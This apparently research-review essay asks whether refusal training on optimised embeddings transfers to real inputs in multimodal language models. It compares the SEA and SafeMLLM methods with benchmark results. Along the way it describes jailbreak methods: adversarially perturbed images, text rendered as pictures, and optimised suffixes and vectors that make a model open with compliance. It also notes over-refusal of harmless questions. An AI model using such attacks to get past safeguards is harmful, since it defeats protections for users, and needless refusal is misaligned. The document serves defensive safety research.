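# Does refusal training on embedding vectors that no image or sound can produce transfer to real inputs?

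## How images and sounds become vectors, and which vectors no input can produce

A multimodal language model accepts images, video or sound as well as text. A separate network first converts the image, video or sound into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of the input, such as a patch of an image or a stretch of sound. To teach the model to decline harmful requests, developers usually train it on real files, for instance a photograph of a bomb with a question about it and a refusal. Some researchers instead adjust the numbers in a set of embeddings directly, without a photograph, until the model describes them as "a bomb". They then add the request "how to make this product" and train the model to refuse.

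Suppose a user of that model then uploads an ordinary picture of a bomb with the same request. The text alone is harmless, so a refusal depends on how the model interprets the picture. The picture's embeddings differ from the ones used in training, which very likely no picture could produce. Transfer means that training on such embeddings still changes the model's behaviour on real files.

### From a file to an answer

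Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, write the path from input to answer as

y = LLM(P(M(z)), x)

Here z is the image, video or sound file, x is the text that comes with it, and y is the answer. M is the modality encoder, the network that turns the file into embeddings. P is the projector, a small network that maps those embeddings into the language model's input embedding space, which also contains an embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word). The language model takes the projected embeddings and the text embeddings as one sequence and generates y.

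LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears often in this research, turns each image into 576 vectors. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues built it by joining the language model Vicuna to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and returns an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each patch. A two-layer projector then widens each embedding to 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version (*How Vision Becomes Language*, 2026) and to 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter version (*X-LLaVA*, 2024).

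Some newer models depart from the formula. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes how Qwen3-VL sends its language model four sequences of visual embeddings. One enters at the input layer, and the model adds the other three to early layers after it. Anyone who optimises only the input sequence has to decide what to put in the other three.

Lu and colleagues note that developers mostly leave the encoder M frozen when they fine-tune. A frozen encoder returns the same embeddings for a picture of a bomb before and after refusal training, so any change in the answer must come from how the projector and the language model handle those embeddings.

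### Refusal training and its score

Write c for everything the model receives (the text and the embeddings) and π(a | c) for the probability it gives to an answer a. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides a written refusal a for each harmful request and lowers

−log π(a | c),

which makes the refusal more probable, token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a pair of answers to the same request, a preferred one a (the refusal) and a rejected one b (the harmful answer). It also keeps a frozen copy π₀ of the model from before the training, and it lowers

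−log σ( β · [ log(π(a | c) / π₀(a | c)) − log(π(b | c) / π₀(b | c)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer, with both gains measured against the frozen copy.

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) applies both methods to recent models with real images. It uses VLGuard, a set of images with questions and safe answers, for SFT, and 30,000 examples from SPA-VL, a set of preference pairs, for DPO. Both losses depend on the image only through c, so one can skip the encoder and insert an optimised embedding E without changing the rest of the training code. The model then computes LLM(P(E), x).

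The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged unsafe, so a lower ASR is safer. Lu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each answer. The ASR also falls when a model misreads the file and gives a harmless answer, so a low ASR is evidence of refusal only if the model interpreted the file correctly. Lu and colleagues found that models given video often produced safe outputs because they had misinterpreted the clip.

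### Why most embeddings have no picture behind them

A colour picture for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder returns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers in total. A smooth function cannot fill a space that has more dimensions than its input. For example, a smooth curve on a sheet of paper covers no area however much it winds, because a single number, the position along the curve, fixes each point.

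The same holds for the encoder, by a short argument. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and cut the space of all possible pictures into small cubes of side ε. There are about ε^(−338,688) of them. Over this bounded range the encoder stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, so the outputs from one cube fit into a ball with a radius proportional to ε and a volume proportional to ε^589,824. All the balls together have a volume of at most a constant times

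ε^(589,824 − 338,688) = ε^251,136,

and this goes to zero as the cubes shrink. The reachable embeddings, meaning those that some actual file produces, therefore take up none of the volume. A point drawn at random from the space is unreachable with probability 1.

The shortfall begins at the encoder's first step, which linearly maps the 588 numbers in each 14 × 14 pixel patch to 1,024 numbers. *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* (2026) writes this step as a matrix to compare two kinds of noise. Pixel noise passes through the matrix and spreads unevenly, while noise added directly to the embeddings spreads equally in all directions. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, at least 436 of the 1,024 directions for each patch are ones that pixel noise cannot reach.

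The counts differ for other designs. The model in *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) cuts a picture into 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, or 602,112 numbers, and its encoder returns 1,024 × 1,280 = 1,310,720 numbers. The projector then merges the outputs for each block of four patches, which leaves 256 embeddings of 3,584 numbers each. That makes 917,504 numbers, still more than the picture has. The gap is smaller for video, because Qwen3-VL encodes frames in pairs, and two different frames have twice as many pixel values as one picture. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) explains that MiniGPT-4, an older model, compresses a picture into 32 embeddings. Even if the encoder made each of them 4,096 numbers wide, they would hold 131,072 numbers, fewer than the 150,528 in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so for this model the count doesn't show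 that there are vectors the encoder can't produce.

A cruder argument applies to every design and every kind of input. Image files store each colour value as one of a limited number of levels, usually 256, and sound files store loudness in a similar way. There are therefore only finitely many files of a given size, and they can produce only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sets of embeddings.

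None of this proves that a particular optimised embedding is unreachable, because an optimiser does not draw at random. Lu and colleagues start from the encoder's output for a blank image, which is reachable, and then follow the gradient towards a description such as "a bomb". Their loss has no term that keeps the embedding in the reachable set, so it is very unlikely to end exactly there. *Cross the Gap* (2025) does something similar one stage earlier, where patches enter CLIP's encoder, and calls the results "pseudo-patches" because no existing image corresponds to them.

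### A theorem that seems to imply the opposite

A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard building blocks of transformers, the type of network behind language models and most image encoders, are surjective. If an encoder from pixels to embeddings were also surjective, every embedding would be reachable.

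The proof concerns a block of the form g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x, where LN is layer normalisation, a step that rescales its input to a fixed size, and f is any continuous function. Because LN(x) stays within a bounded region and f is continuous, f(LN(x)) is bounded too. For any desired output y, the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)) therefore carries a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map sends some point x in the ball to itself, so x = y − f(LN(x)) and g(x) = y. Since this works for every y, the block is surjective, and so is a stack of such blocks.

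The theorem assumes that the input and output have the same size and that the input vectors can be chosen freely. Images do not allow that freedom, because 338,688 pixel values determine all 589,824 numbers that the first block of LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes in. The theorem therefore does not contradict the dimension count, and the restriction comes from the step from pixels to patches. The projector adds another restriction, since it turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 or more. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same distinction for text. They show that a suitable choice of input embeddings makes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published after its training, but they add that their theorems do not directly cover prompts, where a fixed table turns each token into its embedding.

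### Text, and images that behave like text

Text is the extreme case because its embeddings all come from that table. The language model in *Corrupted but Correct* has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so each position in a text can hold only one of that many points in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Visual embeddings are not restricted to a fixed list. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares them with word embeddings at the language model's input and finds a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between most patches and their closest words (1 would mean the same direction, 0 unrelated directions). *LatentLens* (2026) reports that visual embeddings are also longer than text embeddings in nine combinations of language model and image encoder, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. An ordinary photograph thus already gives the language model embeddings that no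 text could, so whether an embedding is reachable depends on the type of input.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied the text case further inside the model, where a researcher can add a vector to the internal states to change the model's behaviour, for example to switch off refusal. This is called activation steering. They start from a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that two different prompts almost surely never lead to the same internal states. The theorem leaves open whether a prompt can produce every possible state. Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt produces a steered state, whether the added vector is random or computed from the model's own states in the usual way. If someone chooses the vector to force a match with a prompt's state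 at one position, the match fails at the next position.

They also tested this on three small models with up to about a billion parameters. A search that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position recovered the exact prompt from unsteered states, but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they recovered most of the original prompt. So no prompt produced the steered states, but those states were still closer to their own prompt than to any other.

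Some multimodal models handle images the way they handle text, as tokens from a fixed list. Chameleon turns a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024). More recently, *LongCat-Next* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) use discrete tokens for both images and audio. Apertus 1.5 has 131,072 image codes, and its developers convert all training files beforehand, so no encoder runs inside the language model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that rounding continuous image features to a finite list introduces an error, so some detail is lost. In these models, no image or sound can produce an embedding that isn't on the list. Someone who wanted synthetic data for refusal training could search over sequences of codes instead, though there may be no picture that produces a given sequence.

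### Unreachable, far away, and unlike natural data

Adding random noise in the sixth decimal place to the embeddings of a real picture of a bomb gives, with probability 1, embeddings that no input can produce. A language model will still respond to them almost exactly as it does to the picture, because small changes in the input make small changes in the output probabilities. The fact that no input can produce an embedding exactly is therefore a weak argument against transfer, since it is true of nearly every point in the space, including points very close to the embeddings that users' files produce.

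Counting dimensions does not show how far an unreachable embedding is from the nearest reachable one. Because pixel values are bounded and the encoder is continuous, this distance is always greater than zero, but it could be tiny or enormous. Mishra and colleagues leave the corresponding question for text, how close steered states come to natural ones, to future work. For images, one could estimate the distance with the procedure in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024), which changes a picture's pixels by gradient descent to minimise the squared distance between its embedding and a target. In that paper the target comes from another picture, so a perfect match exists. If the target were an optimised embedding instead, the distance remaining at the end would be an upper limit on the distance to the nearest reachable embedding.

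An embedding can also be reachable when the image that produces it looks nothing like a natural picture. Natural pictures occupy a thin region of the space of all pixel values, often called the data manifold, and points outside it are off-manifold. (Mishra and colleagues use "manifold" differently, for the states that prompts can reach.) In an example from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), an optimiser started from a noisy grey image and adjusted the pixels to match the embedding of a given photograph. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the result was a picture people could not interpret. That picture is off-manifold in pixel space even though the optimiser was steering its embedding towards a natural one, so "off-manifold" is ambiguous unless one specifies pixels or embeddings.

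An attacker can alter a photograph slightly to give it the embedding of something else. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* describes attacks on Qwen3-VL that change no colour value by more than 4/255 of its range and align all four visual sequences with those of another picture. How far such changes can move an embedding varies a good deal between pictures. *Corrupted but Correct* allowed changes of up to 16/255 and used 500 optimisation steps to pull the encoder's output towards "A coconut." The optimisation reached its threshold for 47 of 200 pictures, and for 38 of those "coconut" also appeared in the model's free description. All of these altered pictures are real inputs because a user can upload them, so a defence has to handle them however unnatural they are.

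### What the optimised embeddings stand for

Researchers use optimised embeddings in refusal training for two purposes. The first is to represent harmful content, as in SEA, the method of Lu and colleagues. An optimiser adjusts SEA's synthetic embedding until the model describes it as showing a chosen thing. The accompanying request no longer names that thing, so the model has to find the harm in the embedding.

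SafeMLLM, a method from *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), simulates an attack by keeping the harmful request in plain text and optimising embeddings around it to make the model comply. These embeddings need not depict anything. One group goes before the request, where an image would be, and the other goes after it, where attackers append nonsense suffixes. Both groups start from word embeddings and never pass through the encoder or the projector. Because text and image embeddings lie far apart, the group that stands in for an image may well end up closer to text than to any picture.

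The real inputs differ just as much in where the harmful content appears. A picture of a bomb is the closest match to a synthetic embedding of a bomb. If the picture instead shows the word "bomb" in white letters on black, the model has to read it, and the embeddings may not resemble those of the object. Attacks of this type are common. FigStep, for example, puts the harmful request itself into an image as text. Lu and colleagues test speech that contains a single harmful phrase, with the rest of the request in writing, and speech that contains the whole request, with no written text.

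Attackers can also alter files by optimisation. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys many variants, including pictures with small perturbations that push the model towards harmful text and pictures whose embeddings imitate those of harmful content. Yin and colleagues test their method on perturbed images, adversarial text and pictures of text. Training against attack embeddings seems likely to prepare a model better for the perturbed images, where the written request is openly harmful, than for an innocent question about a picture of a bomb. Training on synthetic embeddings of harmful content would probably prepare it better for the innocent question.

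## The case for transfer: vectors the model reads as harmful content

When the encoder is frozen, refusal training changes only how the model handles embeddings. Suppose the model describes a set of embeddings as a bomb, answers further questions as if it had a picture of a bomb, and gives building instructions when asked. Refusal training on these embeddings should then attach the refusal to the model's interpretation, "a bomb". A real photograph of a bomb leads to the same interpretation, so the model should refuse there too. Lu and colleagues put this most plainly in the *SEA* preprint, where they write that images for safety training "do not necessarily need to be understandable by humans", provided that the model takes them for the harmful thing.

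On this view, it doesn't matter whether any file could produce the embeddings. But the argument assumes that the model arrives at "a bomb" in much the same way from the optimised embeddings as from the photograph. If the embeddings lead to the word through different internal features, a model could learn to refuse them and still answer questions about the photograph.

### The cost of real training files

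Each example for multimodal safety training needs a request, a safe answer and a file that supplies the harmful content, and all three must fit together. Lu and colleagues argue that such examples are expensive to collect and that developers must collect new ones for each new kind of input. As a possible future input, they mention electroencephalograms, which record electrical activity in the brain. Developers could generate the files from text instead, but good generators do not exist for every kind of data.

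Training on text alone takes far fewer resources. Lu and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2024), who found that it works only when the written request is itself harmful, as in a question about using "the product in the image" to rob a bank. If the text asks only how to make the product and the picture shows a bomb, text-only training does little.

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model that accepts text, images and sound. The only safety datasets available to them contained text or image-text pairs. DPO on one text-only dataset lowered the ASR for pictures of harmful phrases from 62.32% to 40.48%, and DPO on another lowered it to 50.44%. SFT on VLGuard's images lowered it to 13.56%. These figures count only inputs the model understood.

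Image training also helped with speech. DPO on the images in SPA-VL reduced the ASR for spoken phrases from 49.75% to 16.94%, compared with 26.82% for the better of the two text-only datasets. The datasets also differ in their texts, so the images may not explain the whole difference. Still, refusals learned from one encoder's embeddings seem to have transferred to another encoder's, which gives some indirect support to the idea that refusals do not depend on the exact training vectors.

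### From a written request to a training example

SEA starts with 3,000 text requests that Lu and colleagues took from SafeRLHF, a collection of requests with preferred and rejected answers. Two thousand of the requests are harmful, including one that asks how to get a bomb and threatens to blow up a police station.

GPT-4o-mini extracts the harmful phrase, here "bomb", and classifies it as a product or an activity. It also rewrites the request without the phrase, so the example now begins "Tell me how to obtain this product". If the phrase describes an activity, such as hacking into government databases, GPT-4o-mini turns it into a full sentence with a subject, because multimodal models tend to describe pictures in full sentences.

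The next step produces two questions with target answers. The content question is "Please briefly describe the product in the image", and its target is "The image features the bomb". The style question asks for the style of the image, and its target names one of eight styles chosen at random, here "hand-drawn". Lu and colleagues looked at 50 outputs from each model to see how it usually begins such answers and copied those openings into the targets.

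The embedding E starts as the encoder's output for a blank image, a blank video or a silent recording. All the model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the numbers in E to lower

L(E) = −½ · [ log π(y₁ | x₁, P(E)) + log π(y₂ | x₂, P(E)) ].

Here x₁ and y₁ are the content question and its target answer, x₂ and y₂ are the style question and its target answer, and P and π are again the projector and the model's probabilities. The loss falls as both target answers become more probable. The gradient passes back through the language model and the projector and stops at E, so the optimiser doesn't need to find an image that produces E.

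Lu and colleagues also considered optimising raw files or the projector's output. Raw files differ too much in form between input types. Optimising the projector's output would be possible, but developers often retrain the projector. An embedding at the frozen encoder's output has the same form as a real picture's embedding, and developers can mix both kinds in one training set.

After every ten updates, the procedure checks the model's answers. For a product, the answer must contain the exact phrase. For an activity, all but one of the words must match, which allows for a change of tense. The style description must appear in full. The search ends when both answers pass or after 100 epochs. If it reaches the limit without passing, SEA keeps the last version of E anyway. On one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, an embedding for LLaVA-1.5-7B took 23.86 seconds on average. One card would therefore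 need about 20 hours for 3,000 embeddings, and the work can be split across several cards.

For refusal training, SEA joins E to a prompt that tells the model the image shows a product and asks it to "comprehend it and respond to the question below", followed by the rewritten request. The target answer is a refusal written by Llama 2, an older Meta model, because many of the preferred answers in the SafeRLHF dataset still contained harmful material. For DPO, the rejected answer comes from the dataset.

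The rewriting should leave the embedding as the only source of harm, but in the bomb example the threat against the police station stays in the text. A model could learn to refuse this request from its words alone.

### How the model interprets the optimised embeddings

Lu and colleagues optimised the embedding to produce a target answer to one particular question, so getting that answer is weak evidence that the embedding represents a bomb in general. They therefore asked about the content in three other ways, such as "Could you explain what is occurring in the image?", and counted how often the answer contained the target phrase.

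| Model | Input | Optimisation succeeded | Content named under reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | images | 98.17% | 87.76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | video | 93.67% | 69.52% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | audio | 98.37% | 97.15% |

The audio embeddings pass this test almost every time. The video score drops by 24 points, so even among embeddings that met their targets, at least a quarter of the reworded questions did not elicit the content. Those embeddings may encode one expected sentence more than they encode a scene.

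The models described some of the better embeddings in more detail than the targets contained. The target for the bomb was a single word and a style, but untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B described a black-and-white cartoon of a bomb in the centre with a burning fuse on the left. When Lu and colleagues asked how to make the product in the image, it began to give instructions. Qwen2-VL-7B described a money launderer who buys gold bars, jewels and expensive watches, none of which were in the target sentence. The optimiser may have found the model's concept of the thing, which would explain the extra details. But a language model would also add such details after writing the word "bomb", so we can't tell whether they are in the embedding. Lu and colleagues saw hallucinations with some other embeddings.

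They also measured how much the embeddings differ from one another, using cosine distance (0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions). The average for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.031 with the style question and 0.030 without it, so in both cases the embeddings for thousands of different requests all point in nearly the same direction. This is probably because each search starts from the same blank image and ends as soon as the right words appear. They cite the difference between the two averages as evidence that the style question adds variety, and without it the model called every embedding a black-and-white photograph.

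Lu and colleagues don't report how far apart the embeddings of real pictures are, so there is nothing to compare this with. If real pictures differ much more, SEA trains the model in a small region around the blank image's embedding, and its refusals have to transfer from there to the embeddings of photographs. But an image file can produce the blank image's embedding, so embeddings close to it would be near at least one real input.

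Some searches fail because the model doesn't know the harmful thing. Lu and colleagues give the examples of a threat in a local dialect and a poisonous regional food. They argue that keeping the failed embeddings does not reduce safety, because a model can hardly give useful instructions for something it doesn't know. They add that a model should still recognise and refuse such things, and that getting it to do so without real data remains an open problem.

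### Tests on image, video and audio files

The image tests come from MM-SafetyBench, which turns each harmful request into an innocent question about a picture. The picture may be a scene generated by Stable Diffusion, the harmful phrase written out, or a scene with the phrase below it. A fourth task gives the original request as plain text. Lu and colleagues used eight of the benchmark's thirteen categories of harm, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They dropped categories such as financial advice because they thought expecting the model to refuse those requests was too strict.

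They found no published safety benchmark for video and no finished one for audio, so they built VA-SafetyBench from the same requests. One video task uses five-second clips from a video generator, and a person chose the best of five clips for each harmful phrase. Another shows the phrase word by word in white text on a black background, and the hardest adds three seconds of the written phrase to the end of a clip. The audio tasks use computer-generated speech for the whole request, for the harmful phrase alone, or for the phrase after three seconds of white noise.

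VA-SafetyBench uses each of its 972 requests in three video tasks and three audio tasks, for a total of 2,916 videos and 2,916 recordings. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) uses both sets to test guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. Models without the refusal training do badly on the benchmark. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, gave unsafe answers to 6.05% of the plain-text requests but 71.13% of those with the phrase at the end of a clip.

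All of these files are real inputs, so the benchmarks test transfer. But software produced them all, and none is an ordinary photograph or recording.

The next table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the four tasks for each kind of input. "Generated files" means that Lu and colleagues trained on images, videos or speech generated from SEA's target descriptions. They used different generators from those that made the test files. VLGuard also has 3,000 examples and consists mostly of real-world images.

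| Training | Images (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Video (Qwen2-VL-7B) | Audio (Qwen2-Audio-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 34.52 | 20.18 |
| SFT, text only | 13.33 | 8.65 | 11.93 |
| SFT, VLGuard | 5.63 | – | – |
| SFT, generated files | 2.05 | 4.73 | 5.54 |
| SFT, SEA | 1.93 | 0.34 | 2.26 |
| DPO, text only | 24.87 | 8.28 | 16.40 |
| DPO, generated files | 22.64 | 5.23 | 3.34 |
| DPO, SEA | 9.95 | 3.56 | 4.90 |

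On images, SFT with SEA reduced the ASR from 41.7% to 1.93%. Text-only SFT reduced it to 13.33%, about 70% of that drop, without any embeddings, so transfer should be judged by the difference between 13.33% and 1.93%. This difference is largest on the hardest task, the generated scene with the phrase below it, where the ASR was 62.78% before training, 37.69% after text-only SFT, 11.16% with VLGuard and 2.74% with SEA.

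The averages include the plain-text task, which doesn't test image inputs. Without it, SEA's average with SFT is 1.21%, compared with 1.72% for generated images, 6.35% for VLGuard and 15.19% for text-only training, so the order stays the same.

The comparison with generated files, which appears only in the published version of the paper, is the most informative because those files come from the same 3,000 requests as SEA's embeddings. VLGuard differs from SEA in its requests and answers as well as its images. With SFT on images, the generated files and SEA's embeddings end up 0.12 percentage points apart, or about one answer per task. Lu and colleagues report one figure for each method and no repeated runs, so this is a tie. It is also the paper's best direct evidence for transfer, because embeddings that almost certainly no picture could produce worked as well in training as actual pictures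 did.

The result is weaker with DPO. SEA still does much better than text-only training, but its ASR on the hardest image task is 23.20%, twice VLGuard's figure with SFT. This matters in practice because Lu and colleagues recommend DPO, which preserves more general ability. The large gap between SEA and generated images under DPO is hard to interpret. The model trained on generated images also complied with 26.37% of the plain-text requests, compared with 6.84% after text-only DPO, so it seems to have learned little about refusing anything.

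On audio, DPO with generated speech does better than SEA (3.34% against 4.90%, where lower is better). Lu and colleagues attribute this to the high quality of generated speech. If they are right, SEA helps least where a good generator exists. SEA is mainly meant for new kinds of input that have no generator, but it has not been tested on any, since images, video and speech all have generators.

### Figures that disagree

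The paper gives two sets of results for Qwen2-VL-7B before training. Its ASR is 20.18% on generated video and 40.72% on written phrases in the benchmark results, but 64.42% and 71.13% in the training results. The breakdown by category of harm supports the lower figures. The higher ones also appear in an appendix as the scores for two ways of combining a clip with a written phrase, so Lu and colleagues probably copied them into the wrong columns. The higher figures raise the model's average before training from 34.52% to 52.71%. The table above uses 34.52%.

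Comparisons between trained models do not involve that row, so they still hold. The improvement over the untrained model also holds, though it is smaller than it appears from the training results. With SFT, the figure falls from 34.52% to 0.34%, and text-only SFT accounts for about three quarters of this drop.

The preprint also swaps two columns between its summary of the audio results and its breakdown by category. In the summary, Qwen2-Audio-7B scores 24.06% on spoken phrases and 34.31% when white noise comes first. Lu and colleagues corrected the breakdown to match in the published version. The averages are the same in either order, and SEA stays below 5% in both columns. The average for SFT on generated speech is still given as 5.54%, but the paper's task scores average 5.43%. These errors don't change which method performs best.

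### Why optimised embeddings might work better than real images

Lu and colleagues attribute SEA's lead over VLGuard to the quality of its training data. A model may misinterpret a photograph that a person finds obviously dangerous, and training then links the refusal to the wrong content. Generated images and videos also often match their descriptions poorly. SEA's embeddings avoid the problem because the optimiser keeps changing them until the model identifies them as the harmful content.

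The results support this only in part. Generated images close nearly all of the gap between VLGuard and SEA, although Lu and colleagues regard such images as unreliable. Either the images were clear enough or the gap came mainly from VLGuard's different requests and answers. The audio results also fit poorly, because speech loses little of the text's meaning, yet SFT on generated speech left a higher ASR than SEA did.

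The video results are the most puzzling. Qwen2-VL-7B's embeddings did worst under reworded questions, so by this explanation SEA should have helped that model least. But the model ended with the lowest ASR of the three and the largest relative improvement over text-only SFT. Something besides the content of the embeddings may have helped, such as the close resemblance between SEA's training prompts and the test prompts.

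In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether video models misread harmful clips. They asked six models about 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, including VA-SafetyBench. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 94.8% of questions about basic facts such as the setting, visible weapons and the number of people. In a separate check on 300 videos, its description of the harmful intent at least partly matched the reference 82% of the time. Yet the same model gave harmful answers 59.06% of the time when a harmful video came with a harmless-looking question, compared with 33.55% when the question about the same videos was openly harmful.

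So this model usually recognises what a harmful video shows and often answers anyway. That makes misreading a less likely reason for the weaker results with real files, at least for video, but it fits SEA's basic approach quite well. If the model already recognises the content, it lacks a connection from that content to a refusal, which SEA's training examples are meant to teach.

### Follow-up work since 2025

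No other group appears to have published a replication of SEA. In early August 2026, the public repository of Lu and colleagues contained VA-SafetyBench, but the code and data for SEA were marked "coming soon". The survey by Li and colleagues from the same month lists VLGuard and a text-only method among its defences, but not SEA.

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with SEA, using the figures from the SEA paper rather than rerunning SEA. Their method involves no training. They give the model a written instruction to summarise the visual evidence in the video and consider it before deciding whether to answer. With this instruction, Qwen2-VL-7B had an ASR of 0.14% on the videos of VA-SafetyBench, or 0.24% with eight worked examples. SEA's results for the same model are 0.34% with SFT and 3.56% with DPO.

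A near-zero ASR on this benchmark is therefore not hard to reach. The untrained model could already refuse harmful videos when instructed to, so SEA may only have had to make it do so by default. That would make transfer easier to explain, because the training would not have to teach the model what a harmful video looks like. It also makes the video result a less demanding test of the embeddings, since anything that prompts the model to check the video for harm might have a similar effect.

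## The case for transfer: training against the worst vectors an optimiser finds

SEA's case for transfer depends on the model treating an optimised embedding as if it depicted a bomb. Another argument does not depend on what the embeddings depict. Suppose a user writes an openly harmful request and attaches an image designed to make the model comply. If the model refuses the request whatever embeddings accompany it, it also refuses when those embeddings come from a real file.

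Training a model to do this is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns the correct response to inputs altered to make its current version fail. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) describes the available examples of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's refusals) as sparse and too uniform to cover the range of possible attacks. An optimiser can produce new attacks throughout training, so developers don't have to collect them. Li and colleagues add that defenders can no longer assume which kind of input an attacker has altered. Images and text both become embeddings in the same space, so a single search could in principle prepare a model for both.

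### The covering argument

Take one harmful request x with a written refusal r, and let

ℓ(E) = −log π(r | E, x)

be the loss when embeddings E accompany the request. Write R for the set of embeddings that real files produce, and S for the set that the optimiser searches during training. If S contains all of R, then

max ℓ(E) over E in R ≤ max ℓ(E) over E in S,

because a larger set can only have a larger maximum. If training brought the right-hand side down to 0.1, the refusal would have a probability of at least e^(−0.1), or about 90%, with any file an attacker could upload.

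Unreachable embeddings make S larger than it needs to be, but the inequality still holds. The model has to withstand some attacks that no file could carry out, which may make it less capable on harmless inputs.

The argument requires that S contain the embeddings real files produce, and that the search find the worst embeddings in S or come close. An optimiser that stops early returns embeddings with a lower loss than the true maximum. A model could then refuse everything it was trained on and still fail on embeddings that the optimiser missed. Even if both conditions hold, the inequality applies to one request at a time, and refusing new requests still depends on ordinary generalisation.

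### How SafeMLLM trains a model

Yin and colleagues designed SafeMLLM for models with public weights, where attackers can compute gradients. The method alternates between attacking the model and updating it, for 250 iterations.

Each iteration begins with four requests from a pool of 100 harmful questions. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo writes two short replies to each. Reply c opens as if to comply ("Sure, here is a tutorial") and stops before any harmful content. Reply r is a refusal that gives a reason specific to the question. Yin and colleagues ask for varied wording in both, so that the model being trained doesn't learn one stock phrase.

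The attack uses eight free vectors (H) before the request, in place of an image, and eight (T) after it, in place of a text suffix. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the optimiser controls 65,536 numbers in all. The four requests share H and T, so the vectors have to work on several requests at once.

With the model's weights fixed, the optimiser lowers

−Σ log π(c | H, x, T) − λ · Σ log σ( log π(c | H, x, T) − log π(r | H, x, T) ),

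where the sums run over the four requests and λ is 0.1. The sum without σ falls as the compliant opening becomes more probable. The sum with σ is the contrastive term, and it falls as the compliant opening gains on the refusal. Yin and colleagues added it because a model under attack can still refuse if the refusal remains fairly probable. Simply pushing the refusal's probability down can make the model write nonsense, so they compare the two replies instead.

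After 40 steps the vectors stay fixed and the model's weights change. The defence loss has the same form with the two replies exchanged:

−Σ log π(r | H, x, T) − λ · Σ log σ( log π(r | H, x, T) − log π(c | H, x, T) ).

They add a utility loss to this, −Σ log π(y | I, q), over four harmless examples from a set of 500, where I is a real image, q a question about it and y the reference answer. Without this loss, the models refuse many harmless questions. The next iteration draws new requests and starts from new vectors, so the attack always targets the current version of the model. A full run takes about four hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

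Training updates the projector and the language model, the latter through small added matrices (LoRA), while the image encoder stays frozen. The released weights on Hugging Face's *SafeMLLM-LLaVA-7B* page include the retrained projector. But the free vectors enter after the projector, so the defence loss can't change it, and only the utility loss does, using harmless pictures. The model learns its refusals entirely from inputs without an image, and every evaluation on a harmful image therefore tests transfer.

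### Results on six models

Yin and colleagues trained the open models LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, each in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over all six versions, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.

| Attack | Requests per model | Untrained | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images optimised to make the model comply | 100 | 64.00 | 1.50 |
| Images optimised towards toxic text | 40 | 35.83 | 0.42 |
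| Optimised text suffixes | 100 | 59.00 | 0.00 |
| Automatically reworded requests | 100 | 81.17 | 0.17 |
| Pictures of text (FigStep) | 50 | 35.00 | 0.00 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 162 | 16.46 | 0.10 |

On images optimised to make the model comply, unsafe answers fell from 384 out of 600 to 9. On MM-SafetyBench, they fell from 160 out of 972 to 1. The MM-SafetyBench figures aren't comparable with SEA's, because Yin and colleagues used a small version of the benchmark that covers all thirteen categories of harm but includes only the pictures that combine a scene with a written phrase.

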